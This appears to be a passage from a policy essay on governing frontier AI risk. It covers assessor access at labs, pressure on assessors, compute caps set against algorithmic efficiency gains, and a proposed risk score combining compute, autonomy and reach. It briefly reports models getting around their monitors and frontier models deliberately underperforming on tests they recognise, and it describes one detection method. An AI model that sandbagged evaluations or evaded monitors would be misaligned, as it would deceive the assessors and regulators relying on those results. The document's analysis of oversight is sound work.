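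Assessors can't build a track record on catastrophes the way weather forecasters can on rain. A regulator could score assessors on more common events, such as models getting around their monitors, but skill at predicting these might not carry over to catastrophes.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, comes closest to the role the AI Futures Project has in mind. Many companies have shared information with it for its *Frontier Risk Report*, but the report contains no numerical estimates of risk, which the scheme would need. METR's caution is understandable given the Mars case, in which scientists supplied numbers they didn't believe because a rule required them.

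### Access and pressure

Outside assessors can now see more than they could a year ago. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have narrower publication rights. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

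An assessment is more informative when the testers have more access to the model. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes counting the hours that experts spend trying to make a model misbehave, and weighting them by access. An hour with full access to the model's internals would count as one hour, and an hour with only the public interface as 0.2, so 500 hours through the public interface would count as 100 hours with full access. Mehta calls these weights placeholders. More hours of testing reduce uncertainty about how a model will behave, but don't make the model safer.

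Unequal access could also distort the division of a budget. If assessors work inside one company but see only the public products of another, they will probably find more problems at the first. A regulator who turned those findings into risk estimates would penalise the first company for giving assessors more access. To avoid this, the regulator would have to require the same access at every company, or assume the worst about whatever a company keeps hidden.

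Assessment is currently voluntary, which gives companies some influence over their assessors. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors to find their systems safe, and thinks it is hard to build an institution that can withstand this pressure. A government could also abuse the process by pressing assessors to punish a company it dislikes. An auditor can check records to expose a false claim about computing power, but nobody can prove that a risk estimate of 2 percent should have been 0.5 percent.

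The models may also mislead assessors. Mehta cites research in which frontier models deliberately did badly on tests they recognised, a problem that doesn't arise when testing for microbes. The AI Futures Project thinks assessors could probably detect this, for example by training a model further on the tested tasks and checking whether its performance jumps. That requires much deeper access than asking the model questions.

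### Computing power as a substitute

A regulator could avoid these judgements by limiting something it can count. Computing power is the usual candidate, and most proposals for tradable AI permits are based on it. The number of operations in a training run can be calculated from the number of chips, their speed, how long they run and how fully the developer uses them. Data centres can record all of this, much as fuel suppliers do for coal.

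But the same number of operations produces more capability as algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient every year. A training run in a year's time could then match one of today's with a sixth of the operations. Researchers call the combination of computing power and algorithmic efficiency effective computing power. To hold it constant, a cap would have to shrink sixfold a year, or about 14 percent a month:

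| Years from now | Cap that holds effective computing power constant (operations) | Growth in effective computing power if the cap stays at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | none |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 6-fold |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 36-fold |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 216-fold |

After three years, the cap would be close to the computing power OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Far more companies can afford a run of that size than one of 10^26 operations, so the regulator would have many more developers to watch. The rate of improvement is also uncertain. If the regulator expected a threefold gain each year and the real gain was sixfold, effective computing power would double every year and reach eight times the intended level after three years.

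Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives further reasons for doubt in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He writes that better algorithms have contributed more to recent capability gains than more computing power has. Most Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so a fixed threshold at that level would have missed them. Anthropic has a stake in how governments write these rules, but it also has records that outsiders lack. Kaplan adds that public estimates of the models' training compute have typically been too high, so a regulator would need developers' own records to apply even this simple measure.

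Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. That suggests limiting the computing power a company uses for all its research, not only for the final training run. Researchers use computing power to test ideas for better algorithms, so a broader limit would also slow the algorithmic improvements that undermine the cap. It would not stop them, because people can have good ideas without many chips, and developers can learn from one another.

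Another option is to measure capability directly. The AI Futures Project suggests a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges the results of many tests. It also suggests keeping some tests secret so that companies can't train for them. A capability score automatically reflects better algorithms. It doesn't measure safety, though, and two equally capable models can differ greatly in how likely they are to escape control.

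Mehta tries to bring computing power closer to risk with a measure called Effective Compute-at-Risk:

score = effective training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach both run from 0 to 1. Autonomy depends on how freely a model can act, for instance by using tools or working for long periods without supervision. Reach is the share of other systems and users the model could affect if it went wrong. A model with effective training compute of 10^26 operations, autonomy of 0.5 and reach of 0.2 would score 10^25. If its developer connected it to twice as many systems, the score would double.

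This measure is better than computing power alone because it distinguishes a model that runs a company's network from an equally large one in an isolated test environment. But the isolated model would score near zero, and it might not stay isolated. Mehta therefore assigns highly capable models a minimum reach and would recalculate the score whenever their reach changes.

The score is seriously flawed as a unit for a fixed budget because Mehta defines autonomy and reach relative to the leading systems of the day. Suppose a developer's model is rated 0.5 for autonomy, and a rival then releases a model twice as autonomous as any before it. The first model's autonomy rating falls to 0.25 and its score halves, although it is as dangerous as before. The developer could appear to save part of its budget because a competitor had become more reckless. Fixed scales would solve this, but someone would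 have to extend them as models gained new abilities.

The score is also valid only if danger rises in proportion to each of its three parts, and there is no evidence that it does. Developers would also try to lower their scores without reducing the danger. Mehta compares this to the way banks chose favourable assumptions when they calculated their own risks. Regulators responded with a rule that a bank's own figure can't count for less than 72.5 percent of the figure from a standard method. AI companies could similarly publish their own score beside one from standard tables, and auditors could look into any large gap.

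Mehta proposes using a high score to trigger more testing, tighter isolation or a slower release, much as COSPAR now matches its precautions to the type of mission, rather than dividing the score among developers. A rough measure suits this use better than it suits a budget, because a model placed in the wrong band gets too much or too little testing, while an error in a divided budget changes what every other developer may do. Mehta acknowledges that ratios and tiers could give false assurance, because auditors can check a bank's accounts but have nothing equivalent to check for AI capability.
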